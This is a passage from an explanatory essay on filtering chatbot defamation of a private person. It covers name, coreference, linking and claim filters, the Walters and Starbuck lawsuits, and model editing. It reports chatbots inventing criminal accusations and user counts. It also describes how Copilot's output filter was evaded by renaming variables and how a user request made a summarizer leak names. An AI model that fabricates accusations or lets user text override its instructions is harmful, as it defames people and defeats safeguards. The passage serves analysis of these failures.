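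Changes in spelling or punctuation made little difference, but aliases and abbreviations often changed whether the answer was right. In a preliminary test of one model on a different set of questions, 23.7% of pairs gave inconsistent results. Sometimes a model was right only under a person's usual name, and sometimes only under another. But the models didn't treat each name as a separate person. Answers under one name tended to be more accurate the more often the person appeared in the training text under any name. A description is a bigger change than an alias, so it should disrupt recall at least as much, though famous descriptions may be an exception.

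*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that persist however someone words the question, which it attributes to missing or inaccessible information, from errors that occur even though the model answers correctly when the same question is worded differently. If the accusation against Clara is of the persistent kind, the model will still make it when asked about "the treasurer". If it depends on wording, it might appear when the question uses her name but not when it uses her office, or the reverse.

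The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take documented falsehoods, such as those about Brian Hood and Martin Bernklau, and ask a model about each person many times by name and many times by description. They would record whether each answer contained the accusation and whether it contained the name. Suppose, with invented figures, that the accusation appeared in 20 of 100 answers when the question named Clara and in 8 of 100 when it described her only as the treasurer, and that 3 of those 8 also printed her name. Describing her instead of naming her would have cut the accusations by more than half, but the five without her name would get past the filter.

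The best evidence so far from a real case is Robby Starbuck's exchange with Meta AI. He alleges that a description of him led to the riot claim, but both answers contained his name, and he is far better known than a town treasurer.

The other studies suggest that the model is less likely to identify Clara from her office and then accuse her than to accuse her when a question gives her name, at least when it answers immediately and from memory. Written reasoning and web search both make it easier to identify her. A direct link between "treasurer" and "bribery" requires neither, and is probably the most likely way for a resident who never typed her name to read that she took the bribes.

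## Whether a filter can work out who is meant

To stop an accusation that leaves out the name, a filter would have to recognize Clara Venn in "the treasurer", "Owen Hale's wife" or "she". Software for translation and summarization also has to keep track of who a text is about, so researchers have worked on parts of this problem since the 1970s. They usually divide it into three stages:

1. Mention detection finds every mention, meaning any stretch of text that refers to a person, whether a name, a description or a pronoun.
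2. Coreference resolution groups the mentions that refer to the same person.
3. Entity linking matches each group to one entry in a database, or to none. Here the database would be a list of protected people.

Suppose a resident types, "Clara Venn is our treasurer here in Eastmere. What does a town treasurer do?" The chatbot explains the job. The resident then asks, "Did she have anything to do with the bribery?" and the chatbot replies, "Yes. She took payments from a paving contractor and pleaded guilty." The three stages should produce this:

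| Stage | Result for this conversation |
|---|---|
| Mention detection | "Clara Venn", "our treasurer here in Eastmere", "a town treasurer", "she", "She", "a paving contractor" |
| Coreference resolution | "Clara Venn", "our treasurer here in Eastmere", "she" and "She" form one group |
| Entity linking | The group matches the entry for Clara Venn, treasurer of Eastmere. The contractor matches no entry |

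The software must leave "a town treasurer" out of Clara's group, because the phrase refers to the job in general. If every stage works, the software can stop the reply before the resident sees it. It would also stop "She reported the payments", because working out who a reply is about doesn't show whether it is true.

### Finding the mentions

Many detectors label every piece of a text. A recent example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download to remove personal information from documents. It is separate from ChatGPT's name filter. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), it scores 33 possible labels for each word or word fragment. One label is for pieces that are not personal information. The others cover eight categories, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. Each category has four labels, which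 mark the beginning, middle or end of an item, or an item only one piece long.

In "Clara Venn took payments", "Clara" should get the label for the beginning of a name and "Venn" the label for the end. The program picks the sequence of labels with the highest total score, which is roughly

score = Σ *e*(*t*, *y*ₜ) + Σ *T*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ)

Here *e*(*t*, *y*ₜ) is the model's score for giving piece *t* the label *y*ₜ, and *T* is the score for moving from one label to the next. The program rules out impossible moves, such as marking the end of a name before marking its start.

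In tests on artificial English sentences, Privacy Filter found 99.4% of personal names when a clue that they were names came just before them, 95.5% when the clue came just after, and 88.5% when there was no clue. According to its model card, it can miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, initials and references with many honorifics, and it sometimes removes ordinary nouns or the names of public figures or places by mistake.

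Large language models have had similar trouble with unusual names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from something that isn't a person, such as Albanir, a Brazilian name close to "Albania". They put each name into short passages that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or not, and asked models to pick out the personal information.

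| Model | Popular first names found | Easily confused names found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash | Nearly all | 92–93% |

GPT-5 found only 12% of the names that resembled minerals. Flair, an older and much smaller labeling program, found 83% of the confusing names overall, more than GPT-5 did. But the Gemini 3.0 results, which the researchers added after a conference accepted their paper, suggest that strong models have closed most of the gap.

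This weakness matters less to a filter that already has a list of names, because ordinary text matching will find "Clara Venn" however unusual the name is. The filter still needs a detector for other references to her, but Privacy Filter's category for people covers only names, usernames and handles, not descriptions like "the treasurer" or pronouns like "she".

Coreference researchers do test systems on descriptions and pronouns. In their yearly competition, called a shared task, teams run their systems on the same texts. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) report in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* that the best system in the 2026 edition found 87% of the mentions on average, and 88% of those it marked were correct. Both figures are well below the rates for popular names alone.

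### Which phrases people consider identifying

A filter also needs a standard for which phrases can identify someone. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed evidence in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*. They gave 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to twelve law students, who had to hide the identity of one person in each. The students could treat anything on the web as public knowledge, except the judgment itself.

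One judgment concerned Royce Darnell, a microbiologist dismissed by a health authority. The annotator masked his name, year of birth and profession, the name of the health authority, and the name and city of the laboratory he ran. The annotator kept the word "Director" because it revealed little about his identity without the laboratory's name.

Across all the judgments, the students marked 155,006 phrases as personal information and then decided which ones to mask:

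| Decision | Share of phrases |
|---|---|
| Mask as a direct identifier, such as a full name or a passport number | 4.4% |
| Mask as a quasi-identifier | 63.4% |
| Leave visible | 32% |

There were about 15 quasi-identifiers for each direct identifier. Names made up only part of the first row, so a name filter would have covered 2.7% of the phrases. The students also masked many names of other people as quasi-identifiers, because naming one person can identify another, as "Owen Hale's wife" identifies Clara.

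These figures don't carry over directly to chatbots, since a court judgment contains far more dates and institutions than a typical answer. They also depend on who does the marking. The students masked 68% of phrases on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between students. Two careful people can disagree because masking either the birthdate or the employer may be enough to hide someone. Whoever sets up a filter for Clara would face the same choices, without a correct answer to check against.

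Pilán and colleagues left pronouns out because a pronoun reveals little about a person besides gender. That makes sense for a document that no longer contains the name. In a chat, the resident's question may still contain "Clara Venn", and then "she" in the answer is enough to show who is meant.

### Connecting "she" with a name in an earlier message

The coreference stage therefore has to process the whole conversation, including what the resident typed. The shared task's baseline extends a design that Kenton Lee and colleagues published in 2017. For each mention *i*, the program scores every earlier mention *j* that it might refer back to:

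*s*(*i*, *j*) = *m*(*i*) + *m*(*j*) + *a*(*i*, *j*)

The terms *m*(*i*) and *m*(*j*) score how likely each stretch of text is to be a mention at all, and *a*(*i*, *j*) scores how well the two fit together. The option that *i* refers to nothing earlier has a fixed score of 0. The program then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*j*) = e^*s*(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ e^*s*(*i*, *k*)

Suppose that, for "she" in the resident's question, "Clara Venn" scores 4 and "a town treasurer" scores 1. The probabilities are about 94% for Clara, 5% for the job in general and 2% for nothing earlier, so the program links "she" to Clara. It can then link "she" in the chatbot's reply to "she" in the question. If the program gets the first link wrong, the reply may lose its connection to Clara's name.

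Some newer systems have a language model rewrite the text with tags. In *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to copy each sentence and put a number after the main word of every mention. The reply about Clara would become "She₁ took payments from a paving contractor₂ and pleaded guilty", and "Venn" in the resident's first message would also be tagged 1 because both refer to the same person.

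The shared task scores a system by averaging three measures, which compare its links, mentions and complete groups with those that human annotators marked. A perfect score is 100.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best system of any kind | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Best system in the language-model track | 63.0 | 74.3 |

The 2026 tests differed from those of 2025 because the organizers added five collections of texts. On the three English collections, the best 2026 system scored between 77 and 85.

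A language model without special training did much worse. One team gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 detailed instructions and a few examples, and it scored 46.2, below the baseline's 54.5. That probably understates what prompting can do now, because Haiku was the smallest model in Anthropic's range at the time, and because the test includes the pronouns that languages such as Czech and Spanish leave out, which the team's setup ignored.

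Older results looked better partly because they came from easier texts. For years, researchers trained and tested mainly on OntoNotes, which contains news, broadcasts and web pages in mostly short documents. In *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics*, Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli (2026) tested a strong system trained on OntoNotes on PreCo, a collection written in simple everyday English. Its score for finding mentions fell from 0.85 to 0.40. Much of that drop may reflect different rules about what counts as a mention, but even when given the correct mentions, the system linked them poorly, scoring 0.57 against 0.82 for the same design trained on PreCo. A company would probably have to train its filter on real chatbot conversations and pay people to annotate them.

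A filter can also lose track of a person when a pronoun is far from the name it refers to. Bourgois and colleagues' system processes a few sentences at a time, along with a little of the text before them, and treats anyone who doesn't appear in that earlier text as new. If the resident names Clara once and the chatbot then writes a page about municipal accounting, a later "she" could get a new number with no connection to "Clara Venn".

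In the shared task, this system did well on the documents with the longest chains of mentions, while another system with a similar overall score lost roughly 15 points on them. But many of the longest chains come from fiction, which mentions its main characters repeatedly. In a chat, Clara's name might appear once, long before the pronoun.

One collection in the shared task resembles such a chat. It contains transcripts of spoken Czech, some from a project to build a virtual companion for lonely people, and the best system scored 76.7 on it. But the collection's makers cut the conversations into pieces of 50 sentences and marked coreference only within each piece. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a system can connect a pronoun with a name from an earlier piece, which a filter would have to do in a long conversation.

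OpenAI's Privacy Filter failed at something similar. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on conversations that introduce a code word, such as "marigold" for an electricity account number, and give the number much later. The filter missed the number more often when it was further from the code word. The researchers suspect that the filter's training data contained few examples of this kind.

### Matching the group to the right Clara Venn

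An entity linker takes a text *d* and a mention *m* and returns either an entry from a database *E* or the symbol ⊥, which means that no entry fits:

*f*(*d*, *m*) ∈ *E* ∪ {⊥}

Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) do this in two steps in *Select, Don't Train*. A search program first finds up to 16 candidate entries. A language model then gets the text, the mention, and each candidate's title and description, and outputs the number of the best match or "None of the candidates". If both Clara Venns have entries, the words "treasurer" and "bribery" should lead the model to choose the official over the piano teacher.

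They compared this method, which used GPT-5.4-mini, with a linker that chooses the closest match without a language model. Both used the same search program. The scores account for both missed and wrong matches, and a perfect score is 100.

| Test | Without a language model | With GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA, an older test made from Reuters news | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| ShadowLinks, names that a more famous entry shares | 66.3 | 83.8 |
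| ShadowLinks, rare entries with distinctive names | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| Average of nine tests | 82.3 | 88.5 |

In these tests, rarity alone reduces accuracy little if the name is distinctive, but a famous namesake reduces it much more. When Polat and colleagues used Wikipedia's own search for the first step, it ranked the right entry first for only 6.4% of the names with a more famous rival, though the right entry was among the 16 candidates for 82.5% of them. The language model then had to choose the right entry from those candidates, and it sometimes chose the famous one instead. In reports of soccer matches, it repeatedly matched "England" to the country instead of the team.

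Rarity lowers accuracy more when the text and the database are in different languages. Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, tested linkers on captioned pictures in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese, with English Wikipedia as the database. The best earlier system was right 81.1% of the time overall, but scored 15 to 40 percentage points lower on the rarest 5% of entries, depending on how the researchers measured rarity. Every entry in this test had a Wikipedia article, which a small-town treasurer almost certainly would not have.

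A company could write its own entry for Clara, but people with no entry are a harder problem. In most of these tests, the database contains nearly everything the texts mention, so a linker rarely has to return "none". A list of protected people omits almost everybody a chatbot writes about, so a linker using it would usually have to return "none".

Linkers often fail to recognize that a mention has no correct match. When the right entry was missing from the candidates, GPT-5.4-mini recognized this in only about 35% of cases with the search program used for the scores above, and in about 45% with a simpler keyword search. Polat and colleagues tried six models, and none did better than 56% with any search method. They did not test people who are missing from the database altogether. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) did, using historical documents, and found that a Gemma 3 model recognized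 only 18% of the Swedish mentions that had no entry and matched the rest to somebody or something else.

If the piano teacher has no entry, a search for "Clara Venn" will return the treasurer's entry as the obvious candidate. The linker could then block answers about the piano teacher, just as the name filter does. Adding an entry for her would help, but the company would then hold information about a woman who never complained.

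### Small error rates over millions of answers

The errors of the three stages combine. Suppose that, tested separately on answers about protected people, mention detection succeeds 95% of the time, coreference resolution 85% and entity linking 80%. These figures are invented, though the published scores are in the same region. If the errors are independent, the filter catches

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.65

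or about 65% of the answers it should. Real errors probably overlap, because a confusing sentence can cause trouble at every stage. With as much overlap as possible, the filter would catch 80%, and with none it would catch 60%.

Several mentions of a person in one answer give a filter more chances to detect a mention, but not more chances to identify the person. If a reply uses "she" three times, the detector has three chances to find one, but the linker matches the whole group at once, so a single error links all three to the wrong person.

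A filter that caught 65% of the accusations without a name would still be a large improvement for Clara, since the name filter catches none of them. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers in a day, 100 of them concern protected people, and the filter wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others:

| Answers | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| About protected people | 100 | 65 |
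| About anyone or anything else | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Only one block in 155 would concern a protected person. For half the blocks to be right, false alarms would have to fall from 1,000 per million answers to about 6.5. A plain name filter avoids most of this problem because it can't block an answer without a listed name, so its mistakes about identity affect only namesakes.

A company could run a quick check first and send only suspicious conversations to the full filter, such as those that contain "Eastmere", "Venn" or "Owen Hale". If this check sent 1% of all answers to the full filter, including all 100 about protected people, the same 0.1% error rate would produce about 100 false blocks alongside the 65 correct ones. That would be tolerable, but the error rate would probably rise, because the remaining conversations would be the confusing ones, about the piano teacher, the deputy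 treasurer or another resident of Eastmere. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would be 1,000 false blocks, and about 6% of all blocks would be correct.

### Using a strong model as the judge

A company could skip the three stages and give a strong language model the whole conversation and a description of each protected person, then ask whether the reply refers to any of them. The model could use every clue at once, so it might identify Clara from the phrase "the official who approves Eastmere's payments", which a detector built for names would miss.

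Models are also improving quickly at the parts of this task that researchers have measured. In the study by Pham and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 59% of the confusing names, and Gemini 3.0 found more than 90%. In Wen and Li's test of anonymous interviews, models usually named the right person once that person appeared in a search result. A judge given an accurate description of Clara would be in a similar position. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether a current model can tell when a chatbot's answer refers to someone on a list, or how often it would wrongly flag other answers.

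Better reasoning won't make up for missing facts. Pengpun and colleagues tested versions of the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Reasoning alone did not significantly improve accuracy on rare entries. Search alone helped with rare entries but could lower accuracy overall. Combining the two worked best, raising accuracy from the earlier system's 81.1% to 87.9%, and from 47.6% to 63.9% on entries that exist in very few languages. Failed searches caused 72% of the remaining errors.

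This accuracy takes a lot of computing. The model could search up to 20 times for a single mention. Even one pass through a large model takes far more computing than one through a small detector. OpenAI's Privacy Filter uses 50 million of its weights for each piece of text, while Qwen3-32B, one of the models Polat and colleagues tested, uses about 32 billion, or 640 times as many.

Suppose the judge processes 4,000 words and word fragments per answer, counting the conversation and the descriptions of 16 candidates. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million, this costs a fifth of a cent per answer, or $20,000 for 10 million answers. If only 100 of those answers concern protected people, the company pays $200 for each one. The user also has to wait, because the chatbot can't safely show its reply until the judge has finished.

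A cheap first check also reduces this cost. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) describes a system that leaves easy mentions to a conventional linker and sends only difficult ones to a large model. If the judge processed 1% of the answers, the bill would drop from $20,000 to $200. Cost is therefore not a decisive objection to a judge, at least for a company that can afford to run a popular chatbot.

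Users can also interfere with a judge, even unintentionally. Pham and colleagues tested Clio, which Anthropic uses to summarize how people use Claude without employees reading the conversations. Clio's model has instructions to leave out names. When a user's message asked for help rephrasing a text, 3.9% of the summaries still contained an easily confused name. When the message also asked to keep that name intact, the figure rose to 18.2%, because the model sometimes treated the user's request as an instruction for the summary. Popular names leaked at the same rate either way. A resident who wrote "the treasurer in this story is fictional" could mislead a judge in the same way, and someone who wanted the model to produce the accusation could do it on purpose.

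### The file of facts on Clara Venn

A name filter needs two words about Clara. A linker or a judge can match a description only if it has the fact behind it:

| Phrase in the answer | What the filter needs on file |
|---|---|
| "the treasurer of Eastmere" | Her office and the dates she held it |
| "Owen Hale's wife" | Her marriage |
| "a woman born on March 4, 1971, who works at Eastmere town hall" | Her birthdate and employer |
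| "the woman who complained about the paving contract" | What she did at work |
| "Clara Venn", in an answer about piano lessons | Enough about her to rule out her namesake |

To protect Clara from a false statement, the company would have to collect more personal information about her than the chatbot had revealed. Some of it would concern other people, such as her husband. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, so a regulator might ask why the company needs details of her marriage to run a filter.

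The file would also be harder to secure than a list of names. A company can store a name as a hash, a scrambled code that still allows exact matching, so a thief would have to guess names and test them one by one. A language model can't compare a hash with the meaning of a sentence, so the facts have to be readable whenever the filter runs. Anyone who stole the file would get the birthdates, jobs and family ties of people who had complained about false accusations. CNIL already worries about outsiders discovering who is on a list of blocked names, and this file would reveal much more about them.

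The judge could look facts up on the web instead. That would work for Clara's office, which is on the town's website, but not for her birthdate if no website gives it. A search can bring back the wrong person too. Each search would also send details of a private conversation to a search engine.

A smaller file might still be useful. A model that answers from memory can describe Clara only with facts from its training text, most of which come from public sources. A file with her office, her employer and the names of close relatives would cover many of the descriptions a chatbot is likely to produce by itself. It would miss "the woman who complained about the paving contract" if only her colleagues knew about the complaint, but the chatbot would normally use that phrase only after one of them typed it.

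Somebody would also have to keep even this short file up to date. If Clara left office and nobody changed her entry, the filter would block answers about the next treasurer of Eastmere and could miss accusations against "the former treasurer".

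## Blocking the false statement instead of the name

Even a name filter that identified Clara Venn perfectly would block "Clara Venn reported the bribes" along with the accusation. A claim filter is meant to block only a particular false statement about a person, however the model words it. Eugene Volokh proposed a version in 2023 in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy.

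### Volokh's table of false statements

Volokh gives the example of a man he calls R.R. A chatbot had linked R.R. to a federal prosecution that never happened, using invented quotations that it attributed to real publications. R.R. tells the company, which can check with a quick search that the quotations don't exist. The company then adds the false statements to a table, and software compares each new answer with the table before the user sees it.

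Volokh argues that if the company does not act fairly promptly, it is letting its chatbot repeat statements the company knows are false. That would amount to actual malice, the legal term for publishing a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice to win a defamation case in the United States. A court might well treat Clara, a town treasurer accused of taking bribes, as a public official, so she could need this argument too.

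Volokh concedes that the filter would block some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some accusations worded slightly differently, but he says the law would require only reasonable steps, not perfect ones. He thinks a company whose model can do well on the bar exam should have to prove that it can't recognize a person's name in a statement about an embezzlement conviction. He isn't very worried about users who deliberately get around the filter, because they would probably realize that the results were unreliable.

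This works well when strangers ask about someone by name, but it makes the check depend on the name again. "The treasurer of Eastmere took the bribes" would pass, even though nobody was trying to evade the check.

The proposal also covers only some falsehoods. Volokh is inclined not to make a company investigate when a person disputes an allegation that came from a credible source. If the local newspaper had wrongly accused Clara, the company could let the chatbot repeat the accusation.

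### Why blocking exact wording fails

The simplest claim filter would store the sentence "Clara Venn took the bribes" and block those words. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of block on text that models had memorized from their training data. Before the model added each word or word fragment, their software checked whether it would complete a run of ten words or fragments that occurred repeatedly in the training text. If it would, the software made the model use a different one.

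The block stopped every exact copy on its list, and the output generally became less similar to the original. But models still sometimes produced near-copies, with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, had a similar filter, which the researchers easily got around. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game Quake, but Copilot produced the function when they put a comment mark before each line of the prompt or changed the variable names to French.

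A false accusation is even harder to block by its wording, because the model has no original to copy and may phrase it differently every time.

The study also bears on what a company should do after a match. A filter can halt the answer, or it can have the model try again until an answer passes. Suppose a fraction *a* of the model's answers contain the accusation, and the filter misses a fraction *m* of those but never blocks anything else. If it halts, users read the accusation in *am* of cases. If it keeps trying, the share is

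*am* / (*am* + 1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.1, halting lets the accusation through 9% of the time and retrying lets it through 47% of the time, because each retry gives the model another chance to produce a wording that the filter misses. Halting with an error message is therefore much safer when the model generates the falsehood in most of its answers.

### Matching by meaning

Ippolito and colleagues suggested borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which can recognize a paraphrase. Fact-checkers also need to recognize paraphrases, so that they don't investigate the same rumor again when someone rewords it. Researchers have built search systems for this, and a company could adapt them into the first half of a claim filter.

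These systems use an embedding model, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of similarity between vectors *u* and *v* is

sim(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The software compares a new text with every stored claim and returns the closest matches. A slower model can then examine these matches; *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) reorders the best ten. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) also tests narrowing the search beforehand, for example to fact-checks that mention a particular person or organization.

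Similarity alone would be a poor reason to block an answer. "Clara Venn reported the bribes" and "Clara Venn took the bribes" share a subject and most of their words, so their vectors are likely to be close. The filter therefore needs an entailment test, in which a model decides whether the answer, if true, would make the listed claim true as well. If the table contains "Clara Venn took bribes", the two steps should give these results:

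| Answer | Similar to the entry? | Implies the entry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clara Venn accepted the contractor's money in return for favors." | Yes | Yes | The filter halts the answer |
| "Clara Venn reported the bribes." | Yes | No | The resident reads it |
| "A chatbot falsely accused Clara Venn of taking bribes." | Yes | No | The resident reads it |
| "Police are investigating Clara Venn over the bribes." | Yes | No | The resident reads it, though it is false |
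| "Clara Venn teaches piano." | No | Not tested | The resident reads it |

The answer about a police investigation gets past the filter because someone can be under investigation without being guilty. The company could add a broader entry, such as "Someone has accused Clara Venn of wrongdoing." But the sentence about the chatbot's false accusation also implies that entry, so the filter would then block the correction.

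Research on fact-checks shows how large such a table could become, but it gives little evidence of how accurate a claim filter would be. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a competition for systems that search fact-checks, used a collection of 205,751 claims from 142 fact-checking organizations. *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) explains that a search counts as successful if a correct claim is anywhere in the first ten results. A person can quickly pick the right one from ten, but a filter has to decide by itself whether any of them justifies blocking the answer. The competition's scores also don't measure false alarms, because every post in its data had at least one matching claim, whereas almost no chatbot answer would match an entry in the company's table.

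Matching is harder across languages. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (2025) calls it very challenging to match a post with a fact-check in another language. Its example is a Spanish post whose correct match is in Portuguese, while a similar but unrelated claim is in English. If Clara complained in English, a neighbor who asked in Spanish might still read the accusation.

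### What the claim filter gains and what it misses

In the earlier example, 1,000 answers contained the name "Clara Venn" and 30 of them accused the treasurer. A name filter blocked all 1,000. Suppose a claim filter caught 90% of the accusations and wrongly blocked 1% of the other answers. It would block about 37 answers, 27 of them accusations. Nearly all the true statements about the treasurer would get through, as would nearly everything about the piano teacher, but so would three accusations that the name filter blocked.

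These invented figures leave out accusations that don't contain Clara's name. If the company listed the claim without a person, as in "An Eastmere official took bribes," the filter wouldn't have to work out who is meant, but it would block true reports about the officials who did take bribes from the contractor. The company could also list "The treasurer of Eastmere took bribes," but to catch "Yes, she did," the software would still have to connect "she" with Clara.

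The table also contains only falsehoods that somebody has already reported. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, which is separate from the one he settled with Meta, shows how much this could leave out. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, an opinion by a Delaware judge, lists 22 statements that he alleges Google's AI made about him between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Google did not argue that any of them were true. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

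| Subject | Statements |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the Capitol riot | 4 |
| Sexual misconduct, with varying victims and settings | 9 |
| Other accusations, including stalking, faking military service and shooting a man in the leg | 9 |

One entry about the riot would have stopped four of the 22 false statements about Starbuck. A broad entry, such as "Someone has accused Starbuck of a crime", would have caught most of them, but it would also have blocked news reports about his lawsuit. A name filter would have stopped every statement that contained his name. Jimmy Keene, another plaintiff suing Google, alleges that the falsehoods about him kept changing too.

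### Walters v. OpenAI

Volokh's argument depends on notice, meaning that someone has told the company about the falsehood. In the best-known American ruling on chatbot defamation, the court could not test this argument because Mark Walters had sued OpenAI without first asking for a correction.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how the accusation arose. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation, which it did accurately when he pasted in passages of the complaint. When he then gave it a link, it said it could not open documents. After he tried repeatedly, it generated a summary that described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and said he was accused of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that this was false.

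In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings, could not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with actual malice. He had also admitted that the output did him no harm.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would invent things. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's answer that such a rule would make a developer liable for every error no matter how much care it took. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) reports that, to prove actual malice, Walters needed evidence that someone at OpenAI knew this specific output was probably false. A complaint from Walters before Riehl's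 conversation might have provided such evidence.

The part of the ruling about warnings could matter more to other plaintiffs, because if a disclaimer were always enough, notice would make no difference. But Riehl was familiar with the lawsuit and knew that ChatGPT made things up, while a landlord looking up Clara might know neither. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) adds that the court's assumption about readers may become harder to defend as people trust chatbots more.

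In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) urged the court to take a middle position that would require plaintiffs to identify specific, unreasonably risky conduct by the company, including in how it oversees the chatbot after release. Under that approach, a company that ignored Clara's complaint would be easier to fault than one that had only released an imperfect model.

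### Starbuck v. Google

In December 2023, Starbuck posted on X about falsehoods from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, he sent letters that reached Google's legal department. All 22 statements in his suit came after those letters.

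On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck should have revealed what the letters said. Neither side had given the letters to the court, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. She held that the case could proceed at this stage because it was possible that the letters listed the same 22 statements, that they reached the people responsible for the chatbot's output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing.

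She also allowed Starbuck to rely on the X posts, although they concerned an older product and different falsehoods. That leaves open whether a complaint about one invented crime puts a company on notice about the next. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Google said the suit mostly concerned Bard errors it had addressed in 2023. That response doesn't explain the 22 statements, which Starbuck dates to 2025.

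The ruling supports Volokh's theory less strongly than it may appear to. Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could conceivably succeed, a lower standard than federal courts apply. Adams accepted, for now, the chatbot's output stating that it had given falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against him. Chatbots can invent user counts as well as criminal records, so Starbuck will need better evidence later. He will also have to prove actual malice, and Adams left the effect of Google's disclaimers for a later stage.

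### What the rulings ask of a company

Neither court ordered a company to build a filter. In the Georgia court's view, a developer doesn't become liable for a mistake just because it knows its model sometimes makes them. Under the Delaware ruling, a company that allegedly ignored a complaint may have to hand over its records and defend its conduct. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding precedent requiring this at such an early stage, so she did not decide whether a claim filter would work or be enough.

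Lawyers already advise people to document that they gave notice. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), written a month before the Delaware ruling, calls a single error a hard case and recommends looking for repeated falsehoods, prior notice of them and a failure to correct them. Clara can follow this advice only if she finds out what the chatbot has told her neighbors.

Even if courts adopt Volokh's theory, companies may still not build claim filters. Defamation law can penalize a company for letting an accusation through, but not for withholding a true statement. A company that received Clara's complaint could protect itself more cheaply by adding her name to a list of blocked names.

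## Changing or removing what the model has stored about a person

A developer could change the model's weights instead of filtering what it writes about Clara Venn. Knowledge editing changes the model's answer about one fact without retraining the model. Unlearning is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Either change would carry over to every product that runs the changed model, including those that ChatGPT's name filter never covered. However, both methods usually start from the person's name.

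### Finding where a model recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. The researchers first looked for where a model might store a fact. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the numbers for every word or word fragment into new numbers. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then scrambled the numbers for "The Space Needle" and restored the originals at one point at a time to see which points brought back the right answer.

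Across 1,000 statements, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single set of numbers, in layer 15 at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, which for Clara would be the last piece of "Venn".

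### The formula behind an edit

ROME treats one part of a layer as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and its value is a list that represents what the model recalls about that subject. A grid of weights, *W*, connects them, so that multiplying *W* by a key gives the value. To change a fact, a developer works out a key *k*₁ and a new value *v*₁, then changes *W* as little as possible while making sure that *k*₁ now leads to *v*₁:

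*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

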